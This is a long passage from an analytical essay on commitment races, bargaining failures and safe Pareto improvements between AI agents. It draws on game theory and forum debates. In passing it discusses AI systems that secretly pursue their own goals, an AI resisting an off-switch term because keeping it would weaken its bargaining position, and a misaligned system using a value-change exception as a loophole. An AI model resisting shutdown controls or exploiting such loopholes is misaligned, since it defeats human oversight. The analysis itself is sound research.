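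The other large assumption is that commitments can be enforced. A power that believes it can take everything has a strong reason to break its promise, and sanctions or a damaged reputation may not deter it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a greater than 50% chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries could not hold a country with that advantage to its earlier treaties.

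Forethought considers several remedies. The two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small violations, as long as each can see the other's strength and no single violation would be decisive. They could set an expiry date, though both might race to be stronger when it arrives. They could also install AI systems that retaliate automatically, or jointly build an impartial force to police the deal. Each would need to check that the other's systems did what was claimed. Forethought is fairly unsure that any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not.

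A deal can be worth making even if it might not hold. Suppose each side is equally likely to win the race, an agreement to share equally has a 50% chance of holding, and both sides return to the race if it fails. Each side would value this deal at about 707 units, seven times the value of the race alone. But a side that kept its promise while the other secretly prepared to break it could do worse than if it had never signed.

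Even with shared beliefs and perfect enforcement, the two sides would have to agree on a division. At even odds, any split that gives each side more than 1% is better for both than racing, so nearly everything is open to dispute. If each side can bind itself to an aggressive demand before they agree, the demands may be incompatible. The model shows that both sides could gain a great deal from an agreement, but it leaves out the commitment race that those gains could set off.

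Forethought's main worry is that people would make enormously consequential decisions before they are wise enough, and later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. Forethought distinguishes this from the regret of someone who loses a fair bet. Societies don't let children take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts because of the same worry. The paper also gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about stock markets, and they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

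The argument from mutual insurance depends on shared ignorance, so it does not support early deals like the voucher sales, in which the buyers understood what they were getting much better than the sellers understood what they were giving up. Forethought still favours allowing some early deals, with safeguards such as a cap on how much anyone can stake.

Readers have suggested other ways to make an early agreement less rigid. In a reply to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the author's online summary of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that the parties agree only on general principles of exchange and trust wiser successors to interpret them. The parties would get the benefit of an early promise and leave the details for later. But they would still have to decide now who counts as a wise interpreter, the same difficulty DiGiovanni found in binding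 oneself to one's wisest future self. Another reader, OscarD, preferred that the US and China jointly build one AI system that represents both sides' values, because he feared that two lasting powers would keep threatening each other.

### Wars that a binding promise would prevent

Parties can also understand each other perfectly and still fight because one cannot make a believable promise. Fearon traces this problem to settlements that both sides prefer to war but that one side would later have a reason to break.

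A small example loosely based on Fearon's model shows the problem. Two states, A and B, divide 100 units in each of two rounds. In each round A makes a demand, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 units by fighting. A is the rising power, with a 20% chance of winning a war in round one and a 50% chance in round two.

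By round two, a war would be worth 50 − 10 = 40 units to B, so A can demand 60 and B will accept the remaining 40. Even if A takes nothing in round one, B can expect at most 100 + 40 = 140 units from peace. If B attacks at once, it has an 80% chance of winning all 200 units, which is worth 150 after the cost of the war. B therefore attacks, which leaves A with an average of 30.

A binding promise would prevent this war. If A took nothing in round one and bound itself to take no more than 40 in round two, B would get 160 units and A would get 40, so each would gain 10 compared with fighting. Without the power to bind itself, A would demand 60 in round two. Both sides know this, and neither has made a mistake. Clifton and colleagues call this kind of failure a commitment inability problem. As Fearon puts it, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger,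 rather than a later attack.

The example matters to the question of order because more bargaining wisdom would not help. B already knows A's chances, costs and aims, and it attacks because of what it knows. Agents in this position need to be able to commit before power shifts between them, but the argument does not require them to gain that ability before they learn to bargain wisely.

Fearon cites the 1939 war between Finland and the Soviet Union as a possible real case. Stalin wanted tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they did not trust him not to use the islands to press for more. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War. German leaders feared Russia's growing strength, and no Russian promise of later restraint in the Balkans would have been believable, but Fearon thinks this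 fear made Germany more willing to risk war rather than causing the war by itself.

Powell (2006) traces several of Fearon's cases to one cause, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Goldstein expects such shifts between humans and AI systems as developers add data and computing power, as new abilities appear suddenly, and as AI systems help improve their successors. Some bargains would also shift power. For example, an AI system that agreed to let humans keep an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it might resist even if the rest of the deal was generous.

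A could also avoid the war without being able to commit. Fearon notes that a rising state may have a reason to give away some of its new strength. He also notes that European powers sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains when they took territory themselves. An AI developer might similarly limit how fast its systems improve, as Goldstein suggests, though humans and AI systems would have to agree on that limit and enforce it.

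In a second, less reassuring remedy in Fearon's model, B could bind itself in advance to fight in round two unless it receives 60 units. A would then get 40 whether it fought or gave in, so it would gain nothing by refusing. B would again expect 160 units from peace and would not need to attack in round one. The threat would keep the peace as well as a promise would. But if A can also bind itself, it may commit to demanding 60 while B commits to refusing less than 60. War would follow in round two, and B, if it foresaw this, would go back to attacking in round one. The ability to commit therefore removes the original reason for war only if the two sides make compatible commitments.

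### The exposure of an agent that cannot commit

Agents that cannot commit are at a disadvantage against those that can, because a purely calculating agent yields to the commitments it discovers. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo presents this as a danger and does not advise committing first, but a developer could reasonably conclude that its agent needs the ability to commit to protect itself.

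Suppose B binds itself to destroy 30 units of A's property unless A pays 20, and B would lose 5 by carrying out the threat. If A decides each case on its merits, it pays, because losing 20 is better than losing 30. If A had already visibly bound itself never to pay, B would expect to lose 5 by making the threat and would have no reason to make it. A's protection works only if it is in place before B commits. A surrogate goal must likewise be in place before a threatener chooses its target.

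An agent that cannot commit also has to offer more to get others to cooperate. *Making deals with early schemers* discusses whether people could strike bargains with AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own. Such a system would be unsure whether humans would keep their side of the bargain, so humans would have to offer better terms. If the system cared only about the expected payment and thought a promised payment had a 50% chance of arriving, humans would have to promise twice as much. An AI agent that wanted to buy something on credit would likewise have to offer more if the seller doubted that it would pay.

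This argument is stronger for a single developer than for developers as a group. In the last section's game with demands of 80, an agent that gains the ability its counterpart already has is 12 units better off on average, but the counterpart is 48 units worse off. Together they lose more than a third of the total. If neither agent could commit, neither would need protection. The argument supports matching rivals that already have the ability to commit, but it gives much less reason to introduce that ability first.

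An agent that protects itself by committing never to yield to threats must also be able to tell a threat from an ordinary warning. A supplier might tell A that it will sell its last batch of parts to another customer at noon unless A pays the listed price. The supplier is not trying to harm A, and the other customer is real. If A mistakes the message for a threat, it has to refuse and loses the parts, and it cannot change its mind when it discovers the mistake.

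## The case for letting the order depend on the kind of commitment

Some commitments are much riskier than others, a distinction missing from both the case for wisdom first and the case for commitment first. An agent that commits to taking 60 units or nothing may wreck a negotiation, while one that commits to settling a failed negotiation by lottery can prevent a fight. Developers could therefore let agents commit to lotteries early, and to rigid demands late or never.

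Most of the argument for this position comes from an April 2026 research agenda by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems. The group warns that two AI systems could lock their successors into incompatible demands before either has verified what the other is doing. It wants cooperative commitments to advance faster than commitments like these, and focuses on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). These are changes to how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. The group does not say when agents should gain the ability to make each kind of commitment, so the order described below is an inference from its arguments about timing.

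### How a safe Pareto improvement works

The usual method is to reduce the cost of conflict while bargaining as if the cost had stayed the same. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties about to go to war over territory. They could instead tell their delegates to hold a lottery that gives each party the same chance of getting the territory as war would, and both would avoid the cost of fighting.

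Surrogate goals apply the recipe to threats. In an earlier example, B threatens to destroy 30 units of A's property unless A pays 20, and carrying out the threat would cost B 5. Suppose B has bound itself to the threat and A pays 70% of the time. B then expects to gain 12.5, and A expects to lose 23. Now A hands its bargaining to a successor with one extra goal, preserving a stack of worthless paintings. The successor is as likely to pay to save the paintings as to save the property, but burning the paintings would cost B only 4. B expects to gain 12.8 from threatening the paintings, so it prefers that threat. A's expected loss falls from 23 to 14, because whenever the successor refuses, B burns something A never valued.

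This works only if the successor is equally willing to pay in both cases. If it paid less often to save the paintings, B might go back to threatening the property. If it paid more often, B would have a reason to make more threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy with this balance "concession-equivalent" and notes that an agent could follow one without broadly changing its goals. A can also allow for B's doubts about the successor by lowering B's cost of burning the paintings. If B thinks the successor would pay only 65% of the time to save them, threatening them is worth 11.6 to B, less than threatening the property. But if burning them cost B only 1, the threat would be worth 12.65, and B would prefer it again.

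Renegotiation changes what happens after bargaining fails. In the agenda's main example, A and B are negotiating over a successor system's values, and each will attempt a takeover if they fail to agree. A plans to demand 50% of the successor's values no matter what. B plans to demand 80% and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands total 130%, so B triggers the device.

Suppose each agent instead submits a program that makes its original demand but adds a clause. If the other program has no such clause, the agent acts as it had planned. If the other program has one and the demands clash, each proposes that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, and they do so if their proposals match. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%, so they fail to agree and still fight. But they fight without the devices, an outcome both prefer, and neither has conceded anything about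 the successor's values.

### Why the parties need not agree on what is fair

Agents that sincerely follow different rules of fairness can make incompatible demands, as the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky examples showed. An SPI avoids that dispute because the agents don't have to agree on how to divide what they are bargaining over, or even on what would happen without the SPI.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use the game of Chicken to show why this second point matters. The middle column of the table gives the payoffs in their version, with player 1's first.

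| What the players choose | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The players could toss a coin to decide who dares, which would give each an average of 3. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring and rejects the coin toss. Each also has a reason to exaggerate its confidence, since a player who seems certain to dare may scare the other into swerving.

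Before the token game, the players bind themselves to act in a certain way for each pair of answers. They then write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices together. In the real game, player 2 can also concede outright, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this freely. But if player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 must concede and player 1 must pay 3 in return, so they end up with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", a random device makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each.

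Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This change gives each player the same reasons for daring or swerving as before, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that people would play the token game just as they would have played the original. If so, both players do at least as well as before, whatever each believes about who would have backed down. The assumption is plausible for ideal players, but trained systems that respond to the raw size of a loss might dare more often once a crash looks milder.

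Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that, in randomly generated games, SPIs were substantially more frequent and more valuable when players could pay each other than under earlier methods. So agents that can bind themselves to payments have more ways to avoid a harmful clash than agents that can only bind themselves to moves in the game.

SPIs that leave demands unchanged also have an advantage over simpler ways of making peace. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that raising an agent's demands can make conflict more likely, while lowering them can make the agent easier to exploit. Surrogate goals and renegotiation are meant to avoid both problems.

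### Why the timing still matters

An agent that expects conflict to do little harm has a reason to demand more, much as a driver with full insurance has less reason to be careful. In the earlier race to demand 80 of 100 units, where a clash meant a ruinous fight, each agent committed 15% of the time and got 45.5 on average. Suppose they agree to replace the fight with a simulated one that leaves each with zero. If they still commit 15% of the time, their average rises to 48.9. If they adjust to the milder outcome, they commit 60% of the time and their average falls to 32. The agreement therefore helps them only if it doesn't lead them to bargain much more aggressively.

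This is a reason to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitment, as the researcher Caspar Oesterheld has argued. If A gives its successor the surrogate goal first, the successor will decide what to demand while caring about the paintings that a threatener would burn. If A settles its demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will soon protect it, A has little to lose from provoking threats and may demand more than it otherwise would. Other parties could foresee this and refuse to treat the surrogate as a real target. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this order as arguable, and has not yet worked out exactly which decisions an agent must leave to a successor with the surrogate goal.

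Agents can also rule out SPIs by accident, which the group calls lock-out. If B has irrevocably committed to trigger the device whenever A refuses, with no exception for renegotiation, then A's proposal to fight without it comes too late. Developers could also cause lock-out with a rule that looks sensible. The group imagines a company that forbids its AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could approve a change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests letting the system adopt surrogate goals when it cannot possibly consult humans. The group believes this exception would add little risk, but somebody would have to make sure that a misaligned system could not use it as an excuse to change its values in other ways.

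Lock-out can also happen when an agent destroys the other side's reason to take part, for example by raising its demands because it expects an SPI to protect it. Waiting too long could also cause lock-out, since an agent that moves second may lose its chance if it turns out to be harder to make SPIs attractive once one party has committed. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore worries that its own efforts, including planned tests of current models and possibly a checklist for developers, might delay commitments that would have supported SPIs.

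These arguments suggest that agents should be able to adopt surrogate goals and renegotiation clauses before they can bind themselves to demands. The ability to make irrevocable, unconditional demands would come last, if at all. This order is easier for developers than putting wisdom first, because they need not wait until agents understand one another's values and fairness norms. But someone must still understand SPIs well before agents make their first serious bargaining commitments.

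### What researchers have not yet proved

If every party adopts the same SPI, every party does at least as well as before, but this doesn't guarantee that each will choose to adopt it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each would under certain conditions, in a setting where players submit programs that can read one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk would like to relax several of these conditions or understand them better.

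One condition is that if A adds a renegotiation clause and B does not, A must be certain that B will treat the new program as it would have treated the original. The argument that B will do so is that A can withhold its fallback from parties that bargain harder against agents with such clauses, so B would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But B might not examine A's program that closely, perhaps because it fears that knowing the details would leave it open to exploitation. It might notice only that A uses SPIs and bargain harder against all such agents. The group has also found that one of the published algorithms offers its fallback too freely, so a counterpart has little to lose by being more aggressive. It thinks the flaw is easy to fix but has not confirmed this.

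Agents must also be able to verify what others would have done in circumstances that never arose. In the example with the doomsday device, A needs to know that B would have demanded 80% even if A had refused to renegotiate. Otherwise B might normally demand 60%, and demand 80% only from agents that have made a clash less dangerous. B could prove this if it were a readable program, but probably not if it were a large neural network. Surrogate goals may avoid this problem if A delegates the whole negotiation, since B would only have to check the successor's goals. Token games may avoid it too. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) analyses SPIs that rely only on commitments that others can check afterwards, such as a commitment to take the action that the tokens call for.

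The SPI must not cause agents to raise their demands, but researchers disagree about exactly what this requires. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part. An agent might demand 60% from every counterpart, participating or not, only because it expects most of them to take part. If it had known that this counterpart would refuse, it would have demanded 50%. This agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

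The Center on Long-Term Risk finds the argument for participation independence simpler, because a counterpart that takes part is then in no worse a bargaining position than if it had refused. But in the commitment race, agents can satisfy participation independence by committing 60% of the time whether or not a particular counterpart takes part, and still each do worse than if nobody had invented the simulated fight. Foreknowledge independence would limit them to committing 15% of the time.

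The proofs also assume that agents commit independently, but an agent that publicly commits first might influence the others. The group's unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this assumption, though the group has not checked the details. Oesterheld has identified a different gap. Even if an SPI is better for all the agents than their default strategies, they might prefer some other strategy to the SPI.

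The parties may also disagree about which SPI to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for the people they represent. The first person gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, while the second gets 1 from slot 1 and 3 from slot 2. Slot 3 gives each of them 1, and without a meeting both get nothing. If each assistant expects the other to give way, both insist on their favourite slot and the meeting never happens. An SPI could replace every such failure with a meeting in slot 3, but the first assistant would rather replace it with slot 1 and the second with slot 2, so they have the same disagreement again.

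Their partial solution has each program announce a set of fallbacks it would accept, and that set can depend on the one the other program announces. The programs then choose from the fallbacks that appear in both sets. Each can safely include a fallback that gives the other side no more than it would have gotten by conceding completely. Slot 3 gives the second person 1, the same as accepting slot 1 would have, so the first assistant doesn't reward stubbornness by offering slot 3. The second assistant can reason the same way, so both people get at least 1. In general, each party gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. The researchers also show that players with these kinds of beliefs may do no better than this.

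The guarantee is worth a lot when conflict is destructive, but it may be worth nothing otherwise. If A and B are dividing 100 units and failure leaves both with zero, the efficient outcomes include splits that give one side nothing, so the guaranteed payoff is also zero. If failure instead means a fight that leaves each with −150, the guarantee makes each of them 150 better off. SPIs of this kind can prevent a catastrophe, but agents would still need bargaining wisdom, or luck, to avoid losing an ordinary deal.

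### Commitments that leave room for learning

Another way to make early commitments safer is to let agents revise them. Abram Demski defended this idea in a 2024 post on updateless decision theory (UDT), *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He begins with a puzzle about an agent that never revises its commitments. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for money. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent a larger sum only if the agent would have paid on heads. An updateless agent pays on heads because paying looked like the better policy when the odds were even. A week later, the predictor asks for money again based on the same toss. The agent still judges its policy by the original odds, so it pays again, and by the same reasoning it would pay every week if asked.

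*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) proposes that such an agent should revise its commitment when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. In its example, another game of Chicken, Alice faces a predictor that foresees her policy and chooses its best response. Alice loses 1 if she swerves, 10 if they crash, and nothing if she dares and the predictor swerves. She expects the predictor to swerve if she always dares, so she commits to always daring. The predictor dares anyway, and Alice considers for the first time that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever she does.

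A closed-minded Alice would keep her commitment and crash. An open-minded Alice asks how likely she should have considered a crazy predictor at the start, and what policy she would then have chosen. If that probability is *p*, she loses 10*p* on average by always daring and 1 by swerving. She swerves if *p* should have been above one in ten and otherwise stays firm. So Alice abandons a commitment only when the new possibility should have seemed likely enough at the start to change her original choice.

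An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice by daring, knowing that this will make her think of crazy predictors and swerve. She loses 1, while a closed-minded Alice would have deterred it and lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, an agent cannot both follow the policy that looks best from its improved standpoint and be safe from such exploitation. They prefer an agent that accepts some exploitation. An agent that revised its commitments only when nobody could exploit the revision would always dare in this example, and would crash into any predictor that really was crazy.

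A more familiar device is a contract that either side may leave for a fixed penalty. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) analyses such contracts for software agents. In one example, a contractor that waits will find someone to do a task for a price between 0 and 100, with every price equally likely, so it expects to pay 50. The worker it might hire now will find other work that pays between 0 and 110, and expects to earn 55. No fully binding contract can suit both, because the contractor won't pay more than 50 and the worker won't accept less than 55.

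Suppose they agree on a price of 52.5, and the contractor can leave by paying a penalty of 30 and the worker by paying 20. The worker decides first. The contractor will leave only if it finds a price below 22.5, which has a 22.5% chance. The worker will leave only for an offer above about 87, which has about a 21% chance. The contractor's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the worker's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Each can take an unusually good outside offer, and the penalty compensates the other.

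The worker sometimes stays when leaving would seem better. With an outside offer of 80, it could pay the penalty and keep 60, which is more than the contract price. But if it stays, the contractor may leave, and the worker then gets the 80 plus another 30, so staying is worth about 65.4 on average. Sandholm and Lesser show that both sides can gain from these contracts despite such tactics.

They add that an agent could bid based on a rough estimate, calculate more carefully if it wins, and leave if the contract no longer looks good. Being able to leave for a penalty thus reduces how much an agent must understand before it signs. A high enough penalty makes a contract fully binding, so developers could also introduce the ability to commit gradually, starting with small penalties and raising them as the agents' judgement improves.

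### Whether revocable commitments invite exploitation

The main objection to commitments with an exit is that others will exploit the exit. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60%, unless they verify that the other has made an incompatible demand. Although this exception could prevent a clash, each may make its demand unconditional because it expects the other to see the exception and respond with a high demand. The scheduling assistants fail for the same reason. Each expects the other to demand its own favourite slot but to yield to a program that always insists, so each submits one.

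Exit penalties don't solve this problem when the commitment is a demand. Suppose A and B each commit to demanding 60 of 100 units. B's commitment is irrevocable, but A can accept less if it gives up a deposit. Without a deal, both get nothing from the division and A keeps its deposit. If the deposit is 10, A does better to accept 40 and lose the deposit, which leaves it with 30, so B profits from its firmness. If the deposit is more than 40, A refuses and both get nothing, so the clash returns. Exit penalties are better suited to agreements, where both sides have already accepted the terms and the penalty goes to the side left behind.

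SPIs are less vulnerable to the objection because an agent with a renegotiation clause keeps its demand when it meets resistance and agrees only to a less destructive outcome if bargaining fails. If that outcome gives the other side no more than conceding would have, the other side has no reason to become more stubborn to reach it. Open-minded updatelessness lacks this protection, as Alice's loss to the ordinary predictor shows.

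### Whether any early standpoint is good enough

The researcher Martín Soto doubts that an agent can know enough early on to bind itself permanently. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that such an agent can let its later actions depend on what it learns, but says it must choose which actions will depend on which information before it has learned much. Letting its actions depend on more information helps it respond better in some situations but lets other agents exploit it in different ones. Soto argues that no rule for making this choice works regardless of the agent's initial beliefs. Agents that start with different beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash, as agents with different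 ideas of fairness do.

Soto thinks open-minded updatelessness does not remove this trade-off, but helps identify which partial commitments look safe given current knowledge. Another participant in the discussion replies that an open-minded agent can take into account any specific reason to stop revising its commitments, and that if it knows of none, it has no good grounds to stop. This is a fair answer for an agent that merely suspects it has overlooked something. But an agent in a commitment race has such a reason, because it expects others to exploit its willingness to revise.

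SPIs also require an agent to rely on its early beliefs, since it has to judge how parties that opt out will react. But it does not have to estimate its counterpart's values, idea of fairness or likelihood of backing down, all of which an agent that binds itself to a particular share has to get roughly right.

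## Whether general ability brings bargaining wisdom by itself

The arguments so far assume that an agent can be clever enough to bind itself and still do it foolishly. Some people who have thought carefully about commitment races doubt this. An agent that can rewrite its own code, or prove to a stranger what its code will do, must already be good at programming and at reasoning about others. Most people see that two rigid demands may clash as soon as they look at the game of Chicken. Such an agent could presumably see this too and look for something better to commit to. Agents would then learn to bargain wisely by the time they could commit, so nobody would need to plan the order.

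Kokotajlo anticipated this objection in *The Commitment Races problem* and answered that the pressure to commit early would make agents act before they had finished thinking. Yudkowsky disagreed in an exchange with him about the post, arguing that races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when faced with a commitment.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky's alternative is to refuse unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable, a policy that DiGiovanni's Alice had never heard of. A player who considers an even split of $10 fair would accept a demand for $6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time. Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because the refusal rate depends on the size of the demand, not on its timing.

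The table applies the policy to A and B dividing 100 units, where both get nothing if they fail to agree. B makes a binding demand, and A considers 50 each fair. A agrees slightly less often than the table shows, which keeps B's average payoff just under 50.

| B's demand | How often A agrees | B's average | A's average | What A would get by always agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Always | 50 | 50 | 50 |
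| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 | 40 |
| 80 | 62.5% | 50 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 95 | 53% | 50 | 2.6 | 5 |

A gets only slightly less by resisting than by giving in. The difference is at most about 8.6 units, when B demands about 71. An agent that always refused unfair offers would also deter B, but it would get nothing whenever it met someone who had already committed.

The policy also reduces the losses from honest disagreements about fairness. In the earlier conflict between the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash rules, A demanded 66.7 units and B demanded 50, so both got nothing. If B instead follows Yudkowsky's policy, it accepts A's demand just under 75% of the time, because it considers 50 to be A's fair share. A then gets nearly 50 on average and B nearly 25, even though they still disagree about what is fair. One defender of the policy adds that a mature agent should not change its idea of fairness merely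 because others keep rejecting its offers. Otherwise, they could move it towards their own idea by refusing often.

Yudkowsky's confidence comes partly from his earlier thinking about the Prisoner's Dilemma. He devised timeless decision theory, an account of rational choice, because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew this about each other would have to defect in a one-off game, and suspected they would find a way out. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races, especially when the argument concludes that the less intelligent agent wins.

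But Yudkowsky has not derived his policy from a general theory. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, replied that he had worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to be stuck at roughly the same place. Dai knew what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game, but not how to turn that reasoning into a decision rule. He also found it plausible that there is no tidy solution, and that very able agents would still race, but with cleverer commitments. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic problem he does not know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution should have.

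This concession weakens the case for letting agents learn to commit and to bargain wisely in whatever order happens by default. If the people who know the problem best have a promising policy for one game and no general method, an agent would have to do better than they have before it starts making binding commitments.

### What the policy assumes about everyone else

Yudkowsky's policy deters B only if B expects to meet it. Suppose B cannot tell its counterparts apart, and 20% of them always give in, while the rest follow the policy. If B demands 80 units, it gets 80 from those who give in and an average of almost 50 from the others, or about 56 overall. A fair offer earns 50, so B does better to make the unfair demand.

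Those who resist can restore the deterrent by refusing more often. To bring B's average back to 50, they can accept a demand for 80 only about 53% of the time instead of 62.5%, so each of them loses more deals because others give in. If more than 62.5% of counterparts always give in, B gains by demanding 80 even if everyone else refuses every time. It would help if B could inspect its counterparts, because it would then have no reason to make unfair demands of those who resist, though it could still make them of the rest.

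The same calculation supports Kokotajlo's qualified optimism. He thinks agents have a strong reason to bully when they are confident that others respond only to consequences, but a reason not to when many others resist bullying, because the bully then wastes resources, gets into fights and may unite others against it. He also doubts that realistic agents will start out responding only to consequences unless somebody builds them that way, since evolution, culture or training will usually have given them some resistance to exploitation. An agent that understands the race has a further reason to acquire such resistance.

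Kokotajlo sketches an agent that pursues the best expected outcome but refuses any action it recognises as letting itself be exploited. This depends on how well the agent recognises exploitation. An adversary might find a demand that the agent fails to recognise as exploitation, and an agent that sees exploitation where there is none will turn down good deals. Kokotajlo thinks these difficulties may be manageable, since an agent facing a much more intelligent adversary is in trouble anyway. He also suggests that the agent could refine its idea of exploitation over time, as long as it applies its current idea to its own reasoning about changes.

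DiGiovanni doubts that such a defence works reliably, because the other side can reason in the same way. An aggressive agent may conclude that it will lose bargaining power if it compromises, and so adopt its own strict rule against accepting a fair share. It may even refuse to learn that others resist, because it expects the knowledge to weaken its position. If it later carries out a ruinous threat, it is keeping a commitment it expected to benefit from, so it isn't being stupid in any simple sense.

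Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said an agent that never gives in cannot be exploited, because an aggressor gains nothing from it, though the aggressor may still hurt it. He and DiGiovanni both expect such commitments to be rare. DiGiovanni thinks an agent would want to make one only if it had extreme values and little to lose, though he is unsure what AI systems with the wrong goals would want.

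The philosopher Derek Parfit described the same danger in 1984. He distinguished warnings, which would be bad only for the listener if carried out, from threats, which would be worse for both speaker and listener. In his example, two people share a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. One makes himself into someone who always fulfils his threats, then enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since his master would now gain nothing by threatening him. But the master momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The slave ignores the threat, the master fulfils it, and both die.

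Parfit's slave was right to change his disposition, because doing so almost certainly ended his slavery. The disaster happened because someone else's memory lapsed once. General ability should make such lapses rarer, but when each side has a binding policy, the safety of both depends on the less careful side.

A critic in the discussion raised a further difficulty, which arises even if neither side makes a mistake. Yudkowsky's policy gives B a reason to adopt A's idea of fairness. B could respond with a policy that punishes A more the further A's idea of fairness is from B's, which would give A the same reason to adopt B's idea. If both hold firm, neither can shape the other's incentives.

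Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents would not compete to stay one step ahead of each other in this way. Against an opponent who tried to, he would refuse any offer below $9, no matter what. The critic granted that superintelligent agents could behave as Yudkowsky hopes, but asked why most of them would. The principle that one's policy should never reward an opponent for outmanoeuvring it is itself a norm of fairness, which agents might not share. A young superintelligence that believed most others were predicting its behaviour and adapting to it would want to be stubborn.

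### Committing without looking

Some defenders of the view that able agents will cope say agents can instead avoid learning about the other side's commitments. In the game of Chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded and cannot see it. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post proposed adding a scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved. If both drivers use a blindfold and scanner, they are back in the original game, and neither has a reason to remove the wheel. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is itself rather like making a commitment, because the driver commits to acting on prior beliefs in the hope that the other will notice and adapt. If both drivers guess wrong about what the other is wearing, they can still crash.

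A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, works this idea out for artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that learn about each other by simulation and may never exchange a message. It argues that such agents are not in a hurry. Each can take its time, as long as it decides before it reads the other side's commitment and before it has thought with so much computing power that the other side can no longer simulate it. Each agent knows that reading first would expose it to threats, so it decides what to claim without looking at the other's commitment.

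Two agents that decide this way could still make incompatible claims. The author proposes that each agent punish an excessive claim in proportion to its size. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie. Each first destroys anything the other holds above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Each agent's punishment prompts more from the other, but the shares settle where each share *s* satisfies *s* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *s*), which gives *s* = 47. Each agent claimed one point more than an even split and ends up with three points less than one.

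Likewise, if each side claims *x* points more than half, each ends up with 50 − 3*x* percent. Two claims of 55% leave each side with 35%, two claims of 60% leave each with 20%, and at about 67% nothing remains. Rigid commitments would have destroyed the whole pie even at 51%. The rule therefore protects agents that guess each other's claims nearly correctly, but does little for agents that guess badly. The author expects superintelligent agents to guess well, because they will understand their own biases and each other's.

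If the rule did not punish shortfalls, an agent facing a claim of 51% would end up with 49% whether it claimed 49% or 70%, so it might as well claim 70% in case the other side turned out to be timid. If both sides punish shortfalls, the agent that claims 70% ends up with 28% and its counterpart with 9%, so the deterrent does more harm to the side that claimed almost exactly half.

A day after publishing the argument, its author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent thinking about what to claim might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by its threats. Three days later he reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could improve on the policy by adding an exception that has it give in to any counterpart that committed itself before it could have known about the exception. The agent would then avoid a fight with such counterparts without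 encouraging others to become like them, since by definition they were not responding to it.

But if clever agents add this exception, agents that bind themselves without thinking get what they demand. An agent would win by committing in ignorance, as long as it did not know that this was the winning strategy. The race then returns in a form that general ability cannot solve, because an agent able to understand the trick can no longer use it and can only lose to agents that do. The author still thinks that proportional punishment would keep small overlaps from becoming disasters.

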